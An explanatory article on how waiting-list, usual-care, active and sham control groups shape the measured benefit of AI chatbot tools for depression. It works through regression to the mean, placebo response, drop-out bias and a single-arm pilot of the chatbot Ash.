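# Waiting-list, usual-care and placebo controls in trials of AI companion tools for low mood

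## What a control group removes from a measured improvement

AI companion tools are programs that hold a continuing personal or supportive conversation with their user, by text or voice. To find out whether such a tool helps people with low mood, researchers usually give it to them for a few weeks and compare their scores on a depression questionnaire before and after. The scores tend to fall, but they also tend to fall among people who never use the tool. A trial therefore needs a control group, whose participants spend the same weeks doing something else or nothing in particular. The researchers subtract the control group's change from the tool group's change and attribute the remainder to the tool.

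The size of the remainder depends heavily on what the control group was doing. Some trials put the control group on a waiting list, some leave its members to their usual care, and some give them a book or another chatbot. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* that the findings of a trial of a psychological treatment depend as much on the control condition as on the treatment. Cochrane's *Control interventions in randomized trials among people with mental health disorders* expresses the same view and reports that trialists have little consensus on how to design or report their controls.

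### The tools

Chatbots date back to at least the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a research program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) sorts its successors by how they produce a reply. A rule-based chatbot follows a prewritten decision tree. A retrieval-based chatbot picks the ready-made reply that best matches the user's message and its context. A generative chatbot composes new sentences, nowadays with a large language model (software that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). The term "AI conversational tool" covers all of these.

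A control that keeps everything except the active part is much harder to specify for a generative tool than for a scripted one. A scripted tool's content is a finite list from which an investigator can remove one item, while a generative tool produces different words for every user. However, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* describes the half-natural language of scripted tools as inflexible and often a hindrance to any sense of a bond.

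Tools also differ in their purpose. Woebot is a therapy product that delivers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that trains people to examine their thoughts and change their habits. ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people also use for comfort. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, 2026) cites a UK study in which 37% of adults had used such tools for emotional or mental health support. Replika is a companion product. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task-oriented chatbots, which help with exercises or information, from social-oriented ones, which mainly offer interaction and emotional support.

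### Scores, randomisation and effect sizes

Many of these trials measure mood with the PHQ-9. Respondents rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the lowest scores for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. They checked the scale against independent interviews with 580 patients. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of the patients with major depression and correctly excluded 88% of those without it. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* reports later pooled data on about 44,500 people, in which these figures were 88% and 86% against semi-structured interviews. Against fully structured interviews, the scale identified only between 67%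 and 75% of cases.

The PHQ-9 is a decent measure of depression, but it relies on self-report, and in most chatbot trials participants know whether they got the tool.

In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 primary-care patients in the UK four times, two weeks apart, and asked them each time whether they felt better, the same or worse. A fall of about 2 points in questionnaire scores best separated patients who felt better from those who felt the same. Scores also fell among patients who felt the same, though by less, and Kounali and colleagues say this is not well understood. In a trial, a modest drop in the score can therefore happen without any improvement that the person would report.

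Randomisation means that chance alone decides who gets the tool. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in severity, past treatment, likelihood of recovering anyway, and things that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference comes from luck or from something that happened after allocation. That includes the effects of the tool itself and of participants knowing whether they were given it.

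To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers convert the result into a standardised mean difference, written d:

d = (average fall in the tool's group − average fall in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. The effect size d is the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation, and g is the same measure with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Kroenke and colleagues found PHQ-9 standard deviations of 6.1 among patients with major depression and 5.4 among those with milder depressive disorders, so one point on the scale is a little less than 0.2 standard deviations.

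Trials divide score differences by different measures of spread, so their results can be misleading to compare. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, the gap between people who felt slightly better and people who felt the same was again about 2 points. Dividing it by the spread of *changes* in score (between 3.2 and 4.5 points) gave roughly 0.6. Dividing the same 2 points by a spread of 5 gives 0.4.

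### What the change is made of

Suppose the average in the tool's group falls from 14 to 8. *Can pill placebo augment cognitive-behavior therapy for panic disorder?* gives the traditional breakdown of such a change into regression to the mean, the natural course of the disorder, the non-specific effects of therapist and setting, and the specific effect of the treatment. For a conversational tool it helps to split the non-specific part and to add a term for the trial itself:

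change in the tool's group = natural course and regression to the mean + effects of being assessed + expectancy + attention and alliance + specific effect

Low mood comes and goes, and people tend to volunteer for a trial when it is bad, so their mood tends to improve even without treatment (natural course). Regression to the mean also lowers scores. Anyone who gets into a trial by scoring high on one particular day probably scored that high partly by chance, perhaps after a terrible night, and the chance part mostly won't recur at the next measurement. The size of this drop depends on how reliable the questionnaire is and how strictly the trial selects participants.

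Being in a study also affects participants. They repeatedly answer the same questions about their mood, hear from the study staff, and know that they are being watched. Researchers call the effect of knowing this the Hawthorne effect.

Expectancy is how much a participant believes that the assigned condition will help. This belief may improve mood directly and may also change answers on a self-report scale, and PHQ-9 scores can't separate the two effects. Attention and alliance cover the time spent using the tool, getting replies, and the user's sense of a bond and shared goals. Druart suspects that both expectancy and attention and alliance are unusually strong with language-model chatbots, because their adaptive, seemingly empathic replies may raise both expectations and engagement. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) adds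 possible influences specific to software, such as beliefs about technology.

The remaining improvement is the specific effect, the part due to the ingredient that in theory makes the tool work. In a CBT chatbot, that ingredient might be catching a gloomy thought and checking it against the facts.

Which part of an improvement counts as specific, though, depends on the theory of how the treatment works and can't be determined from the data. Enck and Zipfel (2019), in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, point out that a therapist's empathy is a nuisance factor in a drug trial but an active ingredient in psychotherapy. If a companion tool is supposed to lift mood by providing company, then company is the specific effect, and a control that offers equally good company removes the effect being tested. The same control would be right for a CBT chatbot, which is supposed to work through CBT techniques.

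### Placebo response and placebo effect

A 2018 consensus statement by 29 researchers, quoted in Kirsch's *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect. The placebo *response* is all the change that follows an inactive treatment, including natural history and regression to the mean. The placebo *effect* is only the part due to placebo mechanisms such as expectation and conditioning. The researchers were trying to stop people from using "the placebo effect" for everything that happens in a placebo group. *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps* lists other factors this loose usage includes, such as other treatments participants are receiving and observer bias.

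An untreated group separates the placebo effect from the placebo response, which also includes improvement that would have happened without treatment. Kirsch and his colleague Guy Sapirstein estimated both for antidepressants. Placebo groups showed 75% of the improvement that the drug groups showed, and untreated groups showed 25%. Subtracting one from the other leaves 50% of the improvement on the drug for the placebo effect, and the remaining 25% for the drug itself. The comparison is weak because the untreated groups came from psychotherapy studies and the placebo groups from drug trials, so randomisation never made them comparable.

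Trials that randomise people to treatment, placebo or nothing avoid that weakness. Enck and Zipfel report that in such trials, spontaneous change made up about 35% of the treatment effect in depression. They also quote Michael Lambert's well-known breakdown of psychotherapy's results, in which 40% comes from outside the therapy, 30% from factors common to all therapies, 15% from expectancy and 15% from the specific method. They acknowledge that such figures range "from guesses to meta-analyses". The estimates differ and none comes from chatbot trials, but a sensible starting guess is that between a quarter and two-fifths of a measured improvement would have happened anyway.

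### Why the parts need not add up

The sum above assumes that each cause contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* notes that placebo-controlled drug trials generally rely on this assumption. According to *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, nobody has ever proved it.

Drug and placebo effects may not simply add up. Trials in depression, pain and ulcer treatment find larger drug effects where the placebo response is smaller. This may be partly because a large placebo response leaves less room for improvement. If a person's PHQ-9 score would have dropped from 11 to 3 anyway, even an excellent treatment could lower it by only 3 more points. Experiments with everyday drugs give less consistent results. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports that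 the effects of caffeine and of believing one has had caffeine add up for alertness but not for tension, and that placebo alcohol has effects that alcohol does not have when people drink it without knowing it.

Expectation doesn't seem to affect both groups in a trial equally. In antidepressant studies that Enck and Zipfel cite, a 10% higher chance of getting the real drug went with a 1.8% higher probability of responding to the drug and a 2.6% higher probability of responding to placebo. If the same rise in expectation changes the two groups' responses by different amounts, subtracting one group's improvement from the other's doesn't fully remove its effect.

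With a chatbot, the parts of an improvement could easily interact. A user who expects nothing might delete the app on the second day and never reach the exercises, so expectancy would work partly through the specific ingredient. Or the conversation alone might lift a user's mood about as far as it will go, so the exercises add nothing measurable even though they would have helped without it. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* warns that researchers may throw out useful treatments for this sort of reason. The subtraction is still useful because it gives the effect of adding the ingredient to everything else that was already there, but this isn't always the same as the effect of the ingredient by itself.

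### The ladder of controls

With that caveat, the usual control conditions can be roughly ordered by how much they remove from the measured benefit. Each row of the table shows which causes of improvement that comparison removes.

| Comparison | Natural course and regression | Being assessed | Expectancy | Attention and alliance | Still in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before and after only) | No | No | No | No | Everything |
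| Waiting list | Yes | Yes | No | No | Expectancy, attention, specific effect, and any effect of waiting itself |
| Assessment only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Expectancy, attention, specific effect |
| Usual care | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Depends on the care | Whatever the tool does beyond local care |
| Active control | Yes | Yes | If participants find it as believable | Some or all, by design | The gap between two things to do |
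| Sham control | Yes | Yes | If participants can't tell | If it matches the tool | Mainly the specific effect |

The "yes" entries apply when participants are randomised and everyone is assessed on the same schedule. If the tool's group completes weekly questionnaires and the controls complete only two, the measured difference between the groups still includes the effects of assessment.

Waiting-list and assessment-only control groups are almost identical in design. Both receive only assessments during the trial. *Weight change in control group participants in behavioural weight loss interventions*, a review from another field with unusually clear definitions, distinguishes them by whether participants know they will get the treatment later. Lutz and colleagues credit both designs with removing the effects of natural course, regression to the mean, contact with study staff and observation.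 Neither removes the effect of expecting to benefit, since everyone knows who got the treatment. Researchers disagree about whether the promise of later treatment itself changes how people fare.

Usual care is hard to rank against other controls because it can be nearly anything. One participant may get a prescription and weekly therapy, while another gets a leaflet. Mohr and colleagues recommend it when a health service wants to know whether adding the treatment to its current practice, or replacing that practice with the treatment, would improve results. These two questions need different trials. In either case, the effect size is the effect in one arm minus the effect in the other, so if nobody describes the usual-care arm, readers can't tell what the treatment was compared with.

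An active control gives people something to do or use. It can remove much of the effect of expectancy and attention from the measured improvement if both groups believe about equally in what they are given, spend about the same time on it, and are treated with equal care by the researchers. Mohr and colleagues worry about unequal care in psychotherapy trials, where therapists delivering the new treatment often get training and supervision that therapists in the control arm don't. A chatbot trial could have the same problem if only the tool's users got reminder messages and a helpful support desk.

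Active controls also have effects of their own. A book of CBT exercises contains much of what a CBT chatbot contains. If the two groups do equally well, both tools may work well or neither may work, and only a third group given neither could settle which.

A sham control is meant to remove more of the measured improvement, including the part due to expectancy. It should look and feel like the tool, down to the notifications, and leave out only the supposed active ingredient. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly describes a sham as an ineffective device used under conditions as close to real use as possible, and it concedes that this is hard to achieve with software. Lutz and colleagues explain that an app pleasant enough to keep people coming back every day already resembles behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression that gets people to do rewarding things. If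 the pleasant parts are removed, participants may guess that they have the sham. A convincing sham therefore probably has some benefit of its own, which makes the comparison understate the tool's effect, while an unconvincing one fails to control for expectancy and makes the comparison overstate it. Sham designs balance these two problems in several ways, and they differ a lot in which effects they leave in the measured improvement.

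A control group's label is a poor guide to how much it removes from a measured improvement. Of the 14 trials of software treatments that Lutz and colleagues examined, about half used a waiting list or usual care, and the rest used some form of sham under various names, including "digital control", "placebo" and "attention-matched placebo control". Zhang and colleagues count routine care as an active control, in the same category as psychoeducation and self-help books. One review tabulated by Tieu and colleagues covers 13 studies that compared chatbots with educational material, traditional therapy, a waiting list, no treatment or, in two cases, ELIZA.

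### One tool, three results

In this invented example, four groups start with the same average PHQ-9 score and a standard deviation of 5. After eight weeks, the average has fallen by 6 points in the group using the tool, 2 in a waiting-list group, 3.5 in a usual-care group and 5 in a group using a control chatbot. The control chatbot has the same design, daily prompts and friendly chat about the user's day as the tool, but none of the therapeutic exercises.

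- Against the waiting list, d = (6 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8.
- Against usual care, d = (6 − 3.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5.
- Against the matched conversation, d = (6 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.2.

The same tool, with the same users, has a large, moderate or small effect by the usual conventions, depending on the control group. All three figures are correct, but each measures the tool's benefit over a different alternative.

The 0.8 estimates the effect of having the tool now compared with being told to wait for it. For someone with no other help who is deciding whether to use the tool, this is the most relevant of the three figures, as long as people on a waiting list fare about as well as people who simply carry on. The 0.5 estimates the effect of offering the tool where usual care is similar to that in this trial, which a health service needs to know before paying for it. The 0.2 estimates the effect of the exercises, so it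 is the relevant figure if the company claims that its therapeutic method is what makes people better.

The 0.8 figure overstates the effect of the exercises, because the plain chatbot delivered 3 of the 4 points by which the tool beat the waiting list. But 0.2 doesn't show that the tool does nothing for people. Its users ended up 4 points better off than the people who waited, and Kounali and colleagues put the smallest noticeable change at about 2. Users could have got most of that benefit from the plain chatbot. The tool's 1-point advantage over the plain chatbot is less than a typical patient would notice, although that average could hide a few people who gained a lot from the exercises and many who gained nothing.

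Only some of the steps between the groups can be read as the effects of single causes. The first step, 2 points, can roughly be credited to time and the last, 1 point, to the exercises, if the parts add up and the waiting did no harm. The two middle steps, 1.5 points each, can't be read this way because usual care and friendly conversation are different kinds of help. Some of usual care's 3.5 points may come from antidepressants or a good therapist, which have specific effects of their own, and people in the other groups may have been getting some of that care as well. The reading is even less reliable when the figures come from separate trials, as they nearly always do, because the people on one study's waiting list and the people with another study's control chatbot may have already differed at the first questionnaire.

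## Improvement that happens without any tool

In the invented example, the waiting-list group improved by 2 points in eight weeks without using any tool. Real control groups improve by similar amounts, partly because depression often lifts by itself and partly because of how researchers select and question participants.

### Remission without treatment

*Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford, Harris and colleagues, 2012) pooled 19 studies of untreated people, either on waiting lists or in observational cohorts. Remission meant losing the diagnosis or dropping below the threshold on a standard symptom measure. The researchers used a model to estimate that 23% of untreated adults in primary care remit within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year.

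*What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?* (Mekonen, Ford and colleagues, 2022) gives a later, lower estimate. It pooled 16 waiting-list trials and found that 12.5% of untreated participants remitted within 4 to 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 18.0%). The difference is probably partly due to the samples, because in Whiteford and colleagues' model, people on waiting lists were less likely to remit than people in primary care. People who sign up for a trial of a mental health app are looking for help, as people on waiting lists are, so the lower figure is probably the better guess for app trials. Whiteford and colleagues warn that their figures may not hold for severe depression, and Mekonen and colleagues had too little data to check how severity affects remission.

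Remission is also a strict standard. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 12 has improved a lot but hasn't remitted, so a group's average score can fall considerably even if few people in it remit.

### How much control groups change

Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, measured that average fall among 11,803 people in the control groups of 107 randomised trials of digital psychological treatments for depression. The table gives the improvement as g, by time since baseline and by how severe the group's symptoms were at baseline.

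| Time since baseline | All control groups | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 9 to 24 weeks | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 25 to 48 weeks | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Over 48 weeks | 0.77 | too few trials | 0.78 | 1.09 |

The overall improvement over the first eight weeks equals 1.8 points on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5. This is close to the 2 points that Kounali and colleagues found to be the smallest improvement patients notice.

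The later rows are less reliable. Only 24 control groups contributed to the 25-to-48-week figure, compared with 72 in the first eight weeks, and they come mostly from different trials, so the column doesn't track the same people over a year. Tong and colleagues also found signs that trials with little change in their control groups were missing from the literature for the later periods, though not for the first eight weeks. Correcting for this lowers the 9-to-24-week figure from 0.55 to 0.40 and the 25-to-48-week figure from 0.81 to 0.57.

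Not all of this improvement happened without treatment. Usual care was the largest category of control group, and in the trials that reported medication use, about 45% of participants were taking antidepressants. Waiting-list groups improved less than usual-care groups, and researchers disagree about why. The figures are best read as the improvement to expect in a digital trial among people who don't get the tool being tested.

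### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is more noticeable when researchers follow up only people selected by their baseline score, as Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) explain in *Regression to the mean*. Most depression trials select people this way, by setting a cut-off score.

The expected fall is fairly easy to derive. Suppose that nothing happens to the population between two measurements, so its mean and standard deviation (SD) stay the same. Let r be the test-retest correlation: 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position, 0 if a person's second score has nothing to do with the first. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), people who score x the first time will on average score mean + r × (x − mean) the second time. Their expected fall is therefore

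(1 − r) × (x − mean)

For a group, x is the group's average score at entry. If the group consists of everyone above a cut-off c, the normal distribution gives that average as

mean + SD × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − mean) / SD

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the population below z. Putting this average in place of x gives

expected fall = (1 − r) × SD × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

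For example, a trial might admit everyone who scores above 10 on the PHQ-9 from a population with a mean of 6, an SD of 5 and a correlation (r) of 0.7 between repeated measurements. Then z = (10 − 6) ÷ 5 = 0.8, φ(z) is 0.290 and 1 − Φ(z) is 0.212, so φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)) is about 1.37. The people admitted score 12.8 on average at entry. With no treatment and no change in the population, they can be expected to average about 10.8 at the next measurement, a fall of (1 − 0.7) × 5 × 1.37, or roughly 2 points.

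A stricter cut-off or a lower correlation makes the expected fall larger. With a cut-off of 15, it would be 3.3 points. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* reports a two-week correlation of 0.737 in 54 patients, which supports a value of about 0.7 over short periods. Tong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.59 between the start and end of a trial, which raises the expected fall in the worked example from 2 points to 2.8. Averaging two screening scores instead of relying on one would cut the fall to a little over 1 point, according to the extended formula behind the code in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Computing the regression to the mean effect?*.

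Correlations over several weeks are low partly because people's moods really change. The formula's result therefore includes ordinary ups and downs as well as measurement error. Adding a separate allowance for natural recovery would count some of the same improvement twice.

The normal distribution fits PHQ-9 scores only roughly. With a mean of 6 and an SD of 5, it would give about one person in nine an impossible score below zero. Real scores in the general population cluster near the bottom of the scale, with a long tail of high scores. The simpler expression, (1 − r) × (x − mean), needs only a straight-line relation between the two scores. Anyone who knows a trial group's actual average at entry can use it as x without assuming a normal distribution.

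Regression to the mean may also explain why scores fall among patients who feel no different, a question Kounali and colleagues left open. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* reports the same pattern in three depression trials. Among patients who said they felt "the same", scores had fallen by 6.4 points in two of the trials and 4.4 in the other, on a scale that runs to 63. The paper's explanation is that trials recruit people with high scores.

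The severity columns in the table fit this too. According to *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*, a sign of regression to the mean is that the patients with the worst scores have the biggest placebo effect. In the first eight weeks, control groups with severe symptoms improved nearly five times as much as those with mild symptoms. This isn't proof, since people with severe symptoms also have more room to improve and are probably more likely to be getting treatment.

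### Answering the same questions again

Scores can also shift because people have seen the questions before. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe several ways this happens. People tend to report more negative feelings the first time they are asked than they do later, a pattern known as initial elevation. Once they have worked out what a questionnaire is about, they may also set a higher bar for calling themselves anxious. Some may stop reading the questions properly. In one study, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 assessments in a week.

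The evidence for initial elevation is mixed. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found none. Chilver, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration*, gave 655 Australians a distress questionnaire twice, about seven minutes apart. Half answered once about the past 30 days and once about the past 7, in random order. Those who got the 30-day version second scored 2.8 points lower on it than those who got it first, on a scale from 10 to 50. But the other half answered about the past 30 days both times, with only the order of the answer options changed, and their scores didn't fall.

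Most of this research is also on people who answer questions many times a day. The effect is probably small in a chatbot trial that uses the PHQ-9 only four or five times in ten weeks, but a trial without a control group can't rule it out.

### The Ash pilot

All of these causes affect single-arm studies, in which everyone gets the tool. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, a pilot of Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built by training a language model on more than 900,000 hours of mental health transcripts. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of the company, one holds advisor shares, and one has received a research grant from it.

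The participants were 299 US adults who responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms and scored at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.45 at the start to 10.78 at six weeks and 10.21 at ten weeks. Hull and colleagues report a d of 0.93 for the ten-week change in depression, and the improvement held at 12 months.

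The conventions that class an effect size of 0.93 as large apply to differences between groups, which are also what effect sizes in most reports of randomised trials measure. A before-and-after d divides the whole change by a standard deviation, without subtracting the change in a control group. In the invented example, the tool's users improved by 6 points with an SD of 5, so their before-and-after d would be 1.2. The same improvement gave a between-group d of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the control group.

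Turning away everyone below a cut-off can also inflate d, because the remaining scores are bunched together and their standard deviation is smaller. In the worked example with a cut-off of 10, the SD among those admitted is only about 2.4, so the 2-point fall from regression to the mean would by itself produce a d of nearly 0.9. The Ash participants' scores were more spread out, with an SD of 4.95, so their d isn't inflated to that extent.

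If Ash's users came from a population with a mean of 6, the expected fall from regression to the mean is 0.3 × (15.45 − 6), or 2.8 of the 5.2 points by which their scores fell. But people who respond to an advertisement for a mental health chatbot surely feel worse than average, and if their population mean is 10, the expected fall is 1.6 points. Control groups give another estimate of the improvement that would have happened anyway. In weeks 9 to 24, the waiting-list groups that Tong and colleagues studied improved by 0.29, usual-care groups by 0.65 and groups with severe symptoms by 0.70. So a third to three-quarters of Ash's 0.93 improvement might have happened without it. The upper part of that range seems more plausible, because 24% of Ash's participants were also in therapy and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

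Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous remission or placebo effects may explain the improvement. They counter that the improvement exceeds several published benchmarks, including the 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission that Mekonen and colleagues found. But a remission rate and an average fall in score are different quantities. Participants in any benchmark study also entered by different routes, with different levels of severity and different additional treatment.

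The timing of the improvement doesn't show whether the tool caused it either. In the statistical model, PHQ-9 scores fell by nearly 3 points more in the first two weeks than in either of the next two fortnights. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, since most of it appears at the first re-measurement, but so would a tool that works quickly. After week six, median use dropped from about 51 messages a week to 1.5, while the average score stayed down. People may have learned something that lasted, or their episodes may have ended.

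The pilot is much more informative about how people use such a tool, which can be measured without a control group. In the first two weeks, 99% of participants had at least one session. This fell to 72% in weeks five and six, and 35% were still using the tool at some point in the second half of the year.

The same goes for some of the safety findings. Automatic filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for a possible crisis, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed all of those users to appropriate help. The researchers also checked a random 1,200 sessions for crises that the filters had missed and found none. This is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 400, which would mean nearly 20 missed sessions in the whole study. The study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how Ash performs with the users most at risk. Five of the 217 people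 who answered at six weeks had got worse on the PHQ-9, and without a control group nobody can tell whether Ash caused or prevented any such cases.

### Who is left at the end

Another common problem in single-arm studies is that some people drop out before the final questionnaire. Suppose 100 people start using a tool, and 60 of them improve by 8 points while 40 don't improve at all. The true average improvement is 4.8 points. If 90% of the improvers complete the final questionnaire but only half of the others do, the researchers will see an average of 5.8 points, which is one point too high because of drop-out alone.

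In the Ash pilot, 159 of the 299 participants answered at ten weeks. If the other 140 had all stayed at their starting scores, the average fall would have been about 2.8 points instead of 5.2. That assumption is too pessimistic, since 197 people answered at six months, so many of the 140 were still taking part. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, so the 299 exclude anyone who tried Ash and dropped out before then.

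Hull and colleagues found that people who missed questionnaires looked similar to the rest in their background, baseline scores and last recorded scores. That helps, but it can't show how they felt afterwards. When the researchers analysed how individuals changed over time, they did not assume that drop-out was unrelated to outcome, because people may leave when they aren't improving. In that analysis, 57% of participants fell into a group the researchers labelled non-responders.

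Restricting the analysis to engaged users usually makes the bias worse. People who feel better may keep using a tool because they have the energy for it, and people who feel it isn't helping tend to stop. Heavy users will then show more improvement even if the tool does nothing. In the Ash data, more use was associated with larger falls in depression among people the researchers classed as improving, and with smaller falls among non-responders. But the researchers had sorted people into these classes by how their depression scores changed, so we can learn very little from the pattern about whether using Ash more would help anyone.

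### Why randomisation takes care of most of this

Randomisation deals with regression to the mean without anyone having to estimate it. If everyone passes the same cut-off and is then assigned to a group at random, both groups have the same expected fall. In the worked example, each would drop by about 2 points, so the expected difference between them would be zero. Regression to the mean can still create a difference if the groups start at different scores by chance. With an r of 0.7, a tool group that happened to start 1 point higher than the control group would be expected to fall by an extra 0.3 points. Such imbalances shrink as trials get larger, and researchers can adjust for baseline scores.

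Natural recovery cancels out in the same way, and so do the effects of repeated questionnaires if both groups answer them on the same schedule. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* cautions that odd first answers might still distort estimates in controlled trials, because they affect how much scores vary as well as their average. Drop-out is a more serious threat. If dissatisfied users leave the tool group while the control group stays in the trial, the remaining participants in the two groups are no longer comparable, despite randomisation.

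A comparison group without randomisation gives much weaker protection. Lee, Park and Nam (2026), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, tested a chatbot with 37 women at a Korean infertility clinic. They recruited and assessed the comparison group in June and July, and the chatbot group in July and August. Stress and anxiety improved more in the chatbot group, but the difference in depression was not statistically significant. The groups' average ages differed by two and a half years, and any change at the clinic over the summer, or any difference between the groups in where the women were in their treatment cycles, would look like an effect of the chatbot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the programme was feasible.

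## How a waiting list can enlarge an apparent benefit

Randomisation gives the tool group and the control group the same prospects only until people learn which group they are in. Someone who signs up for help and hears that it will come in three months may spend those months differently from someone who never signed up. If waiting slows recovery, the control group recovers less than it otherwise would, and the tool's apparent benefit grows by the same amount.

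### Waiting lists against usual care

Most of the data on this effect come from psychotherapy trials. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy beat waiting lists by g = 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.04) and usual care by 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71). The difference of 0.32 is about as large as the advantage of antidepressants over placebo.

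To find out where the gap comes from, Cuijpers and colleagues also measured how far each group moved from its own starting point.

| | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy compared with control (g) | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Change within the control group (g) | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Change within the therapy group (g) | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Control participants whose symptoms halved | 16% | 19% |
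| Therapy participants whose symptoms halved | 42% | 36% |

The first row compares the groups at the end of treatment, while the next two divide each group's change by the spread of its scores at the start, so the difference between those two rows doesn't exactly equal the first. The control groups differ by 0.27 and the therapy groups by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that therapy probably looks better in waiting-list trials because people on waiting lists improve less, and they advise researchers to stop using waiting lists in trials of psychological treatments for adult depression.

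The last two rows fit that conclusion less well. Therapy's lead in the share of people whose symptoms halved was 26 percentage points in waiting-list trials and 17 in usual-care trials. Differences between the therapy groups account for 6 of those 9 extra points, and differences between the control groups account for 3. The difference between the therapy groups wasn't statistically significant in the main comparison. It became significant after adjustment for trial characteristics, but reversed in the trials with a low risk of bias. Cuijpers and colleagues attribute these inconsistencies to chance because they ran so many tests. They may well be right, but the waiting list might not explain the whole 9-point difference.

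Another worry is that the two kinds of trial differ in more than their control groups. Waiting-list trials recruited more often from the community, used more guided self-help and less individual therapy, and were slightly older. When Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for all the characteristics that differed significantly in one regression, the type of control still predicted the effect size (p < 0.001) and the change within the control group (p = 0.01). The gap in effect sizes also remained when they kept only the trials with a low risk of bias (36% of the total) and when they corrected for publication bias. The gap in the control groups' own improvement was no longer significant after the correction for publication bias (p = 0.25). The regression also couldn't adjust for characteristics missing from the database, such as medication use.

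In *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023) ran 4,281 meta-analyses of 415 trials, one for every defensible combination of inclusion rules and statistical methods. The results depended less on the type of therapy than on whether the analysis relied on waiting-list comparisons, included trials with a high risk of bias, or did not correct for publication bias.

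Cuijpers and colleagues excluded treatments without any human support, which rules out most AI conversational tools, so applying their figures to chatbots is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because any effect of waiting occurs in the control group, which has neither a therapist nor a chatbot. But waiting for an app may feel quite different from waiting for a therapist.

### Harmful waiting or helpful usual care

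People in usual care may improve more than people on waiting lists only because they get more treatment, and not because waiting does any harm. In that case, the waiting list would not distort the result. To show that waiting itself makes people improve less, researchers need to compare people on a waiting list with people who get no treatment and are not promised any.

In 2014, Furukawa and colleagues compared waiting lists with no treatment in a network meta-analysis of trials of CBT for depression, a method that can compare two conditions through a third. If CBT beats waiting by 0.5 in some trials and no treatment by 0.3 in others, then no treatment should beat waiting by 0.2, even if no trial compared the two directly. People on waiting lists improved less than expected, according to a summary in *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (Bendtsen, Gunnarsson and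 McCambridge, 2021). Furukawa and colleagues titled their paper *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*. A nocebo is the reverse of a placebo and makes people worse because of what they expect from it.

The "may" in that title is important because the indirect comparison works only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result. They might not be, since people who agree to a trial that offers half of them no treatment may be less desperate for help than people who join a waiting list. Even a real difference between waiting and no treatment wouldn't show that expectation caused it.

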